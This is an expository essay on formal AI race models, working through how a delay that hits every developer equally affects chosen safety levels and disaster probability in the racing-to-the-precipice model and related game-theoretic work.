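# What formal AI race models predict about a uniform delay to all competitors

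## What a race model contains and what a uniform delay means in one

AI race models describe mathematically how developers of advanced artificial intelligence compete. They belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In these models, a developer who spends less on safety moves faster, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Economists and philosophers use the models to work out when competition pushes developers into risks they would all rather avoid.

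A uniform delay is an outside event that sets every competitor back by the same amount. A shortage of memory chips could cause one, and so could a halt that governments impose on everybody. Developers might take more care because they have more time, or they might carry on as before because nobody has gained ground on anybody else. Whether the delay makes the race safer depends on what exactly is delayed, and on whether "safer" refers to the developers' choices or to the odds of disaster.

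The heads of the leading AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing a slowdown. At a meeting in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's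 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In December, he supported one only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

### A small race

The simplest race model has two competitors, each of which chooses whether to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when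 they could have had 3. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reproduce this table to criticize it. They argue that its numbers are wrong about everyone's interests, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe so much and victory may bring so much less than domination. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) derive a different game from a formal model. When the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. This is a coordination problem, which need not end in a race.

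A model with only a yes-or-no choice about precautions also can't show small changes in care. Suppose that two labs, A and B, each need 20 months to build a powerful system without precautions. Each picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its finished system causes no disaster. Full safety adds ten months, and half safety adds five. The first lab to finish takes a prize worth 1 if its system is safe. Luck also affects who finishes first. Labs that plan to finish together have even chances, and each month of planned lead adds ten percentage points to a lab's chance of finishing first, up to 100%. Both labs get nothing if there is a disaster. A lab also gets nothing if it loses to a safe rival, which keeps the arithmetic short and amounts to setting enmity, the measure of how bad a competitor finds a rival's safe success, at its maximum of 1.

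Write *a* and *b* for the two safety levels. A's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of a safe result:

(1/2 + *b* − *a*) × *a*

A's best choice is then half of (1/2 + *b*). If B chooses full safety, A does best at 3/4, which gives it a lead of two and a half months and a payoff of 0.56 instead of 0.50. B's best reply to 3/4 is 5/8, A's best reply to 5/8 is 9/16, and the replies keep falling towards 1/2. When both labs are at 1/2, neither gains by changing its choice alone. Each then has an expected payoff of 1/4, half of what it would get if both chose full safety, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent instead of zero. In the 2016 racing-to-the-precipice model, developers also trade safety for speed.

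If an outside event delays both labs by twelve months, each arrives at month 32 plus the time it spends on precautions, instead of month 20 plus that time. The lead is the difference between the two arrival dates, so the twelve months cancel and both labs still choose 1/2.

A mishap that delays only one lab does change the labs' choices. If only A loses six weeks, its chance of winning falls by 15 points at any pair of safety levels, and the new equilibrium safety levels are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay was also one-sided, but Anthropic chose it to gain time for security and alignment work, a motive the example doesn't include.

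### The test for a change in chosen safety

The twelve months drop out because neither the gain nor the loss from a small cut in safety depends on when the race ends. If A lowers its safety level by 0.01 from the equilibrium, it arrives a tenth of a month sooner and its chance of winning rises by 0.01. This raises A's expected payoff by 0.005, because only half of its wins are safe. The cut also makes a safe result 0.01 less likely, which lowers A's expected payoff by 0.005, because A wins only half the time. The gain and loss therefore balance.

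In any model where safety can vary by small steps, a delay changes chosen safety only if it changes the gain or the loss from cutting safety a little more. If it shrinks both in the same proportion, chosen safety stays the same.

Discounting is the standard case of such equal shrinking. A discount rate measures how much less a reward is worth for arriving later. At 1 percent a month, a prize that comes a year late keeps about 89 percent of its value, so the gain and the loss from cutting safety both shrink by about 11 percent. Discounting also lowers the equilibrium safety level in the example from 0.50 to about 0.48, because precautions themselves postpone the prize. The delay doesn't change that level.

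Changing other parameters does change the equilibrium. If a month of lead adds eight percentage points to the chance of winning instead of ten, the gain from the small cut drops to 0.004 while the loss remains 0.005. Both labs then want more safety, and they settle at 0.625. A delay would make developers more careful in the same way if it somehow made leads count for less.

Larger models respond to their parameters in the same way, though the arithmetic is harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose a development speed at every moment, anywhere from pausing to racing. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Danger begins once the more capable firm passes a safety threshold, which advances at its own steady rate. Three things favour pacing, in which firms hold back so that safety can keep up: faster safety progress,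 greater danger at any given distance above the threshold, and a lower discount rate. The discount rate matters because disaster ends all future profits, and a patient firm cares more about those. A one-off delay changes none of these parameters, and at most changes where the firms stand relative to the threshold.

In their model, racing and pacing are both equilibria over a middle range of danger. The incentives are the same in either case, so the test, which compares small gains and losses, cannot predict which one the firms will reach.

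### Disaster probability is a separate question

The danger can change even when competitors' choices do not. Explaining why requires the notion of a hazard, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

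Gan separates two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system, and it depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long that takes. Slower development therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. A complete halt suspends the step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps accumulating.

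Suppose the systems already in use in the small race carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the halt lasts a year. The labs then have an 89 percent chance of reaching the end of the race. This reduces the expected gain and loss from cutting safety by the same factor, so both labs stay at 1/2, but the probability of disaster rises from 50 to about 56 percent.

The disaster probability can also fall. Suppose that every new system carries an additional one-in-five risk from causes that its maker's precautions cannot prevent, and that a year of shared research halves this risk. The disaster probability then drops from 60 to 55 percent, with both labs still at 1/2. Research that changes how much a lab's precautions achieve is a harder case, because it changes what the lab loses by cutting safety and so may change the level of safety it chooses.

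How much danger a halt adds depends on what a model treats as the source of risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh attribute all risk to development, so none accrues once both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. The same six-month halt therefore adds risk only in the second model, and this difference does not depend on how carefully the firms behave.

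### Four events under one name

"Everyone is delayed equally" can describe at least four different events, and the test does not treat them alike.

In the simplest case, a one-off delay, every competitor loses the same number of months and then resumes at its old speed, so a three-month lead is still three months afterwards. This is the ordinary meaning of a uniform delay, and the one for which the cancellation above holds.

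A lasting slowdown lengthens the race rather than just moving it later. If both labs work at half speed from the start, including on precautions, a system without precautions takes 40 months and full safety adds another 20. The same small cut in safety then saves twice as many months as before. If a month of lead still adds ten percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, the equilibrium safety level falls to 1/4 and the probability of disaster rises to 75 percent. If a month of lead adds only half as much because the race is twice as long, both labs stay at 1/2. The result depends on the contest function, the formula that turns arrival dates or efforts into chances of winning. This function is an assumption, and modellers often choose it for convenience.

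Removing the same proportion of capability from every competitor can set the leader back by more time than a follower. If a leader at 100 points and a follower at 80 each lose a tenth, they drop to 90 and 72. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. If both gain four points a month, the leader has lost two and a half months of progress and the follower two.

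The last of the four is an equal cut in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI development runs on. Its effect depends on how much research speed changes with compute. In Gan's numerical scenario, quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, so halving every lab's compute slows research by about 29 percent. Research stays slower for as long as the cut lasts. If labs lose the same number of chips rather than the same share, smaller labs slow down more. A loss of 10,000 chips takes a tenth from a lab with 100,000 and a fifth from a lab with 50,000, which on Gan's figures slows their research by roughly 5 and 11 percent.

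### What goes on during the delay

Even a one-off delay of fixed length leaves two things open, and both matter for what follows it.

The effect of a uniform delay depends in part on whether safety research continues. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all compute goes to serving customers from one in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. Capabilities stand still in both, but knowledge accumulates only in the second. Suppose that, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the safety threshold advances at half the firms' top speed. During a six-month halt, it then gains as much ground on the leading system as that system would have covered in three months of racing. If the halt also stops safety research, the distance stays the same, and a system above the threshold remains dangerous for another six months. A hardware shortage may well stop safety research too,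 since that research runs on the same chips as everything else.

A voluntary pause and a shortage also differ in whether the stock of chips keeps growing. Chip factories keep producing during a voluntary pause, whereas a shortage slows or stops that growth. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described a real shortage of components, including high-bandwidth memory, that was holding back the growth of AI, and quoted Hassabis as saying that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. At that rate, labs would come out of a one-year voluntary pause with four times the compute they started with, whereas after a year without new chips they would have no more than they started with.

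## The racing-to-the-precipice model and a delay that hits every team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut their precautions in order to be first. The model, published through Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, can be solved by hand, and several later models of AI races build on it. The paper does not consider delays, but every step of its solution is explicit, so a reader can add a delay and work out its effect.

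### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's AI comes into use, so the other teams' safety levels don't directly affect the danger.

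A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. The small race between labs A and B used the maximum enmity, *e* = 1. At *e* = 0.4, losing to a safe rival is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is an independent random draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures the range of abilities relative to the most a team can gain by skimping on safety. At μ = 0.1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. At μ = 10, skimping cannot make up the difference between two typical teams. Armstrong and colleagues found that near μ = 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

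### How much safety the teams choose

The model's prediction depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

In this case, teams do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams have no reason to behave differently from one another, so in equilibrium they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

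Suppose one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if its capability was less than ε below that of its best rival. The chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning then brings the team *s*, where losing would have brought (1 − *e*)*s*, so the win is worth *es*. The cost falls on the races that the team would have won anyway, a share 1/*n* of the total, in which disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

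ε × *es*/μ = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, then μ/(*en*) is at least 1 and the teams choose full safety. If μ is lower, the disaster probability is 1 − μ/(*en*). With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is 1/2, the same as for labs A and B. The results match because in both races, when the competitors are even, cutting safety by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the chance of winning.

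A team that knows only its own capability *x* can choose its precautions based on *x*, so the equilibrium is a rule *s*(*x*) that all teams follow. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team ends up with a higher score even after precautions, because otherwise a team would gain by discarding some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, and a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1), the chance that all its rivals are less capable.

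A small cut in safety now overtakes more rivals than before. A rival that is slightly more capable also takes slightly more precautions, so its lead in score is smaller than its lead in capability. If *s*′ is the slope of the rule, a cut of ε overtakes every rival whose capability is less than ε/(1 − *s*′) higher. The chance that the best rival falls in that band is

(*n* − 1) × *x*^(*n* − 2)/μ^(*n* − 1) × ε/(1 − *s*′)

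Multiplying this by *es*, the value of a win, gives the gain. The cost is ε × (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1). Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share leaves

*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′)

A straight line through zero, *s* = *kx*, solves this equation when *e*(*n* − 1)*k* = 1 − *k*, which gives *k* = 1/(*en* − *e* + 1). A team's safety level is therefore *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks.

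To get the disaster probability, average 1 − *s*(*x*) over the capability of the winner, which on average is *n*μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the result is

1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

Above that point the most capable teams choose full safety, and the probability becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*).

When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ, the capability gap between them. Winning would therefore be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, where *s* is the leader's safety level, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, which is Δ/*e*,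 or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster with probability 0.7.

The leader cannot be any safer without losing to the runner-up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the runner-up's safety level as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is exactly Δ below the leader's. This makes the two teams' scores equal, so the solution depends on the leader winning ties. Emery-Xu and colleagues avoid that assumption by adding chance to the race and then reducing it towards zero, and they get the same safety levels.

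The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so the disaster probability with public capabilities is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. When μ is larger than *e*, some leaders are far enough ahead to choose full safety, and any lead beyond that doesn't reduce the risk further. The formula then needs an extra term, + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*).

### Putting a delay into the formulas

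The model does not include time. Each team has a capability and a safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. To represent a delay, we have to decide which of these quantities it changes. Armstrong and colleagues did not run the tests below, but the results follow directly from their formulas.

To convert scores into dates, suppose, as in the small race, that full safety delays a team by ten months, so one point of score equals ten months. A team's arrival date is then a baseline date, the same for every team, minus ten months for each point of its score. With μ = 1, the most capable team possible would finish ten months before the least capable one if neither took precautions.

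A one-off delay that moves every arrival date back twelve months is the same as subtracting 1.2 from every capability. The range of possible capabilities moves from [0, 1] to [−1.2, −0.2] but is still one point long. Teams that know nothing still have a chance of ε/μ of overtaking the best rival with a small cut in safety, because that chance depends only on the length of the range. With public capabilities, Δ is the difference between two teams' capabilities, and it doesn't change because both fall by the same amount.

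When each team knows only its own capability, the rule for its safety level depends on *x*, the team's height above the bottom of the capability range, which is set at zero by convention. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team at 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.35. The delay lowers its capability to −0.5, but using that number as *x* would wrongly give a negative safety level, because the bottom of the range has fallen by the same amount. The team is still 0.7 above the bottom, has the same chance of being the most capable, and still chooses 0.35. Every team keeps its rank and its safety level, so the disaster probability doesn't change.

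The same convention makes μ easy to misread. In the formulas, μ is the length of the capability range, so it stays at 1 if every capability falls by 0.2 and the range shifts from 0 to 1 down to −0.2 to 0.8.

Setting μ to 0.8, the new top of the range, would wrongly imply that the delay had made the race more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the average difficulty of developing transformative AI relative to the difficulty of full safety. That description works while the range starts at zero, because the average and the length then rise and fall together. A common delay makes the task harder for every team but doesn't change the length of the range or the differences between teams, and only those differences affect what the teams choose.

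A lasting slowdown that halves the speed of all work, including work on precautions, doubles both the length of every lead and the time a team saves by skimping on safety. One point of score now corresponds to 20 months instead of ten. Whatever safety levels the teams choose, they finish in the same order as they would have without the slowdown. Payoffs depend only on who wins and how safe the winner is, so the teams make the same choices as before.

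Risk does change if a delay alters capability differences without altering the gain from skimping on safety. Suppose a shock takes a fifth off every team's capability, while full safety still sets a team back ten months. The most capable team possible is now eight months ahead of the least capable, so μ falls from 1 to 0.8. For two teams with *e* = 1, the disaster probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when no team knows any team's capability, and from 0.67 to 0.73 in the other two cases. It rises because leads are shorter, so a given cut in safety is more likely to put a trailing team ahead.

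The result is the same if capability differences stay at ten months but full safety now takes 12.5 months, because only the ratio matters. A shortage that slowed safety testing more than other work would therefore raise the danger in this model, even if it hit every team equally. A shortage that mainly affected capability work could lower the danger if it lengthened the leads of more capable teams without slowing testing.

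The table gives the disaster probability after each kind of change for two teams with *e* = 1, starting from μ = 1.

| Change | Effective μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every capability falls by 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every score shrinks by a fifth | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Capabilities shrink by a fifth, the gain from skimping does not | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
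| The gain from skimping shrinks by a fifth, capabilities do not | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are so similar only because enmity is at its maximum. These sensitivities also disappear where teams already choose full safety. If two teams with *e* = 1 know neither team's capability and μ falls from 3 to 2.4, the disaster probability stays at zero because both values are above *en* = 2.

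As in the small race, a delay that shrinks every payoff by the same proportion does not change the safety levels. Bova and colleagues found the same result for proportional changes when they studied a promise by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits. The promise multiplies the payoffs of winners and losers by a common factor, which does not affect the safety choice, but it also brings those payoffs closer together. Only this second effect makes firms more careful, and it is equivalent to lowering enmity.

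### Luck and the length of a lead

The result for a lasting slowdown is less certain than the result for a one-off delay. When labs A and B worked at half speed, their safety level depended on whether a month of lead still mattered as much. The 2013 model avoids this ambiguity because a slowdown stretches capability differences along with everything else, and chance affects only the draw of capabilities. Once capabilities and safety levels are set, the team with the highest score always wins.

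Emery-Xu and colleagues generalize the model to two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and in their version the state with the higher score is not certain to win. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores multiplied by a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. When *m* is low, a state that is well behind may still win through luck. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

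A one-off delay cancels here as well, since it leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. But a slowdown that doubles every score has the same effect on the chances of winning as doubling *m*. Suppose two states have equal and publicly known capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both choose safety level *s*. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, which adds *m*ε*s*/4 to its expected payoff, while the lower safety subtracts ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 2/*m*, so if *m* is 4, both states choose a safety level of 0.5. If a slowdown doubles the length of every lead but luck matters no more than before, *m* is in effect 8, and both states reduce their safety level to 0.25.

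Whether luck grows along with the leads depends on the technology. If a failed training run sets a team back twice as many months once everything takes twice as long, *m* doesn't change and the slowdown is neutral. If lucky breaks come from ideas, which may arrive at the same rate however slow the computers are, the answer is much less clear.

Decisiveness can also change while teams wait. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the United States was spending heavily to build one quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, which in their model usually makes a race more dangerous. If every team learned during a delay which approach would work, decisiveness could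 rise in the same way without any team moving ahead of another.

### Teams that have not reached equilibrium

Armstrong and colleagues remark on time once, saying that if a race lasts a while, they expect a "persistent ratchet effect" in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. They add in a footnote that one could model this process, but they go straight to the equilibrium to keep the model simple.

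The omission matters for a delay because all the tests above compare one equilibrium with another. If teams are still reducing their precautions toward the equilibrium level, a delay may lead them to take fewer simply by giving them more time to reach it.

Suppose that labs A and B both begin at full safety, and that every three months each moves to its best reply to the other's last choice. Each revision halves their distance from the equilibrium at 1/2. If the race ends after two revisions, the probability of disaster is 37.5 percent. A twelve-month delay allows four more revisions and raises that probability to about 49 percent. If the labs had already made six revisions when the delay came, four more would add less than one percentage point.

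Precautions can also rise during the delay. If both labs start with none, perhaps because they have not yet taken the danger seriously, the best replies go up to 1/4 and then 3/8. The same twelve-month delay would then lower the disaster probability from 62.5 to about 51 percent. The direction of movement in the model depends on where the labs begin, so the word "ratchet", which implies movement in only one direction, does not fit.

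The effect also requires teams to revise their precautions on a schedule. If they revise only when a rival acts, for example by releasing a new system, a halt that stops releases also stops the revisions. The teams then make as many revisions before the finish as they would have without the halt, only later.

There is some evidence that rivals' actions prompt such revisions. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would keep its own safeguards more protective. Such an adjustment could be a step of the ratchet, triggered by a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors,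 which could let standards weaken collectively. It also found that some commitments had weakened over time. Developers gave no clear reasons for the changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were responding to competition or making legitimate corrections.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds and had them choose safe or unsafe development in each. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. In an analysis of later rounds covering 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Among players who were level and had just played safe themselves, the odds of choosing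 unsafe development were nearly twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

This gives limited support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis done after the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses failed. Each player's risk affected only that player, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model hits everyone. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent was safe. They moved in rounds, so a long break between two rounds would have given them no additional choices.

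Outside the laboratory, the leading companies have not consistently become less cautious either. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, which Berkowitz described as putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. A public endorsement is weaker evidence than a change in precautions, but we would not expect one if companies were steadily becoming less cautious.

### Can a model without a clock say anything about delay?

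It may seem trivial that extra time changes nothing in the 2013 model, because every team in it chooses only once. Bova and colleagues call it a static game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about what firms can observe and how they coordinate over time do not arise in it. Their own models let firms respond to each other as the race goes on.

The objection is partly right. A team in the model cannot wait to see what a rival does, or promise to be careful for as long as the rival is. If a halt gave competitors a chance to build such an arrangement, the model could not represent it. The model also cannot describe how teams approach equilibrium, which is where the ratchet would operate.

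A common delay still cancels out when arrival dates are put back into the model, as they were above, because it moves every arrival by the same amount. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest over arrival dates, and there too a common arrival leaves the expected prize unchanged. The small race, which had dates from the start, gave the same result.

The model is therefore useful against the argument that developers will be more careful after a uniform delay simply because they have more time. A team in this model skimps on safety because a rival might finish first, and the delay gives the rival the same extra months. Two labs could spend ten months of a twelve-month delay on full precautions, but each would still do better by spending a little less than the other. Anyone who expects the delay to make teams more careful has to name something else it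 changes, such as the length of leads, the cost of precautions, enmity, the number of teams or what the teams know.

The cancellation result applies to a pure shift, a delay that sets every team back equally and changes nothing else in the model. Real delays may well change other things, and the formulas cannot determine whether a chip shortage or a government halt comes close to a pure shift. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), who published the model in *AI and Society*, made its practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

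In the model, disaster can occur only when the winner's AI comes into use, and its probability is defined as 1 minus the winner's safety level. A delay that does not change that level therefore does not change the probability. The model assigns no risk to systems already in use, so it would leave out the danger they added to a one-year halt in the small race. It also does not allow research done during a halt to make the winner's AI safer.

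## Delays that change capability gaps, team numbers, enmity or information

A halt that delays every team by twelve months can still change factors that determine how much safety the teams choose. During the halt, a follower may copy the leader's methods, a new team may enter, two governments may become friendlier, or inspectors may reveal how far each laboratory has got.

Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for the precipice model that show how large the effects can be. The table gives the disaster probability for three races with μ = 1.

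| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Adding a third team makes the race more dangerous in every column, and halving enmity makes it safer. The table has no row for the capability gap because the formulas average over all the gaps the random draws can produce.

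### Capability gaps

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so a smaller gap makes disaster more likely. At *e* = 1, shrinking the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the disaster probability from 0.7 to 0.9. If one point of score equals ten months, as before, the leader's margin falls from three months to one.

An equal halt changes neither the lead in months nor the capability gap at the finish if the teams resume with the same resources.

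However, the same lead in months can be a small or a large lead in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures capability on an index from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that range in the last three. A follower on the same path three months later would be 0.04 behind when it started and 0.5 behind when the leader finished.

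Imitation can close both kinds of lead during a halt. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Gan chose this rate to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is an assumption.

Suppose that a halt stops both teams' own research but not the copying. After *t* months, the gap is exp(−0.106*t*) times its original size. A gap of 0.3 then falls to 0.1 in a little over ten months, which raises the disaster probability in the precipice model from 0.7 to 0.9. If better security halved the rate of copying, the gap after the same time would be 0.17 and the disaster probability would be 0.83. For simplicity, the calculation treats gaps on the two scales as proportional.

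A halt that also stops teams from adopting each other's techniques keeps the capability gap fixed, but the time a follower would need to catch up can still change. At the start of Gan's scenario, the leader is six months ahead, and if it halted alone it would stay ahead for 12 months, because copying slows down as the gap closes. If both sides halt while computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly broke the halt after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that broke it after two years would need 5.7 months.

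If two teams both keep to the halt, the extra computing power lets the trailing team cover the same capability gap in fewer months afterwards. In the precipice model, a lead matters only relative to the time that skimping on safety saves, so the shorter lead makes the race more dangerous unless safety work speeds up just as much.

In another of Gan's models, sharing all research is helpful rather than harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In the precipice model, by contrast, either of two equally capable teams can still get ahead by skimping on safety. Copying during a halt would probably be slow and partial, so it would narrow the capability gap without removing the reward for getting ahead.

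A smaller gap may also sometimes be safer without full sharing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. When the states are bitter rivals and the one behind is fairly capable, the state behind cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, that state holds back until it has caught up, so a smaller gap is more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han also linked falling behind to unsafe choices in their laboratory race.

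Such a gamble cannot happen in the precipice model with public capabilities, because the leader always keeps the runner-up from overtaking. So whether a delay that closes the gap raises or lowers the danger depends on whether a trailing team can deploy a risky system of its own.

### The number of teams

A long halt gives newcomers time to hire researchers and build their systems. It may also cause some teams to run out of money or merge. In the table, going from two teams to three raises the disaster probability by 17 percentage points when nobody knows any capabilities and by 8 points in the other cases. A merger that turns three teams into two lowers the probability by the same amount if μ and enmity stay the same.

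The reason for the increase depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing, each of three teams wins a third of the time instead of half, so it has less to lose by cutting its safety level. If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter, so a newcomer in third place has no effect. But a third team whose capability is drawn from the same range as the others' reduces the average gap between the top two from 1/3 to 1/4, because it sometimes ranks first or second.

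More teams can also make the race safer. Suppose that each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 5, so differences in capability matter much more than skimping on precautions. The disaster probability is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. With two teams, a team skimps only if its capability is below 1.5, and the better of the two falls below that threshold in 9 percent of races. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3, but the best of the five falls below it in only 8 percent of races. Winners that skimp also tend to be closer to the threshold when there are five teams, so they cause a disaster one time in six on average, instead of one in three.

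This exception requires both secrecy and a wide range of capabilities. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. With the same *e* and μ = 5, if all teams knew each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five would raise the disaster probability from 10 to 22 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to have similar capabilities when there are more teams. In Gan's model of a contest over arrival dates, adding labs also makes each lab race harder.

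The risk of disaster depends on how many systems come into use as well as on how many teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's AI as dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's system adds to the risk. In an example without luck, two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1 and know nothing about capabilities. If both systems contribute equally to the danger, rather than only the winner's, each team's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each team still bears all the lost speed from its precautions, but they now affect only half of the danger. A delay could raise the risk in this way if it let a follower finish its system before the leader secured the prize.

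### Enmity

Enmity can change during a delay because the relationship between the competitors changes or because the technology comes to give its owner more or less power. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish these two causes. As an example of the first, they suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. An example of the second is a race for a slightly better fighter jet, in which even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners because losing would do them little harm.

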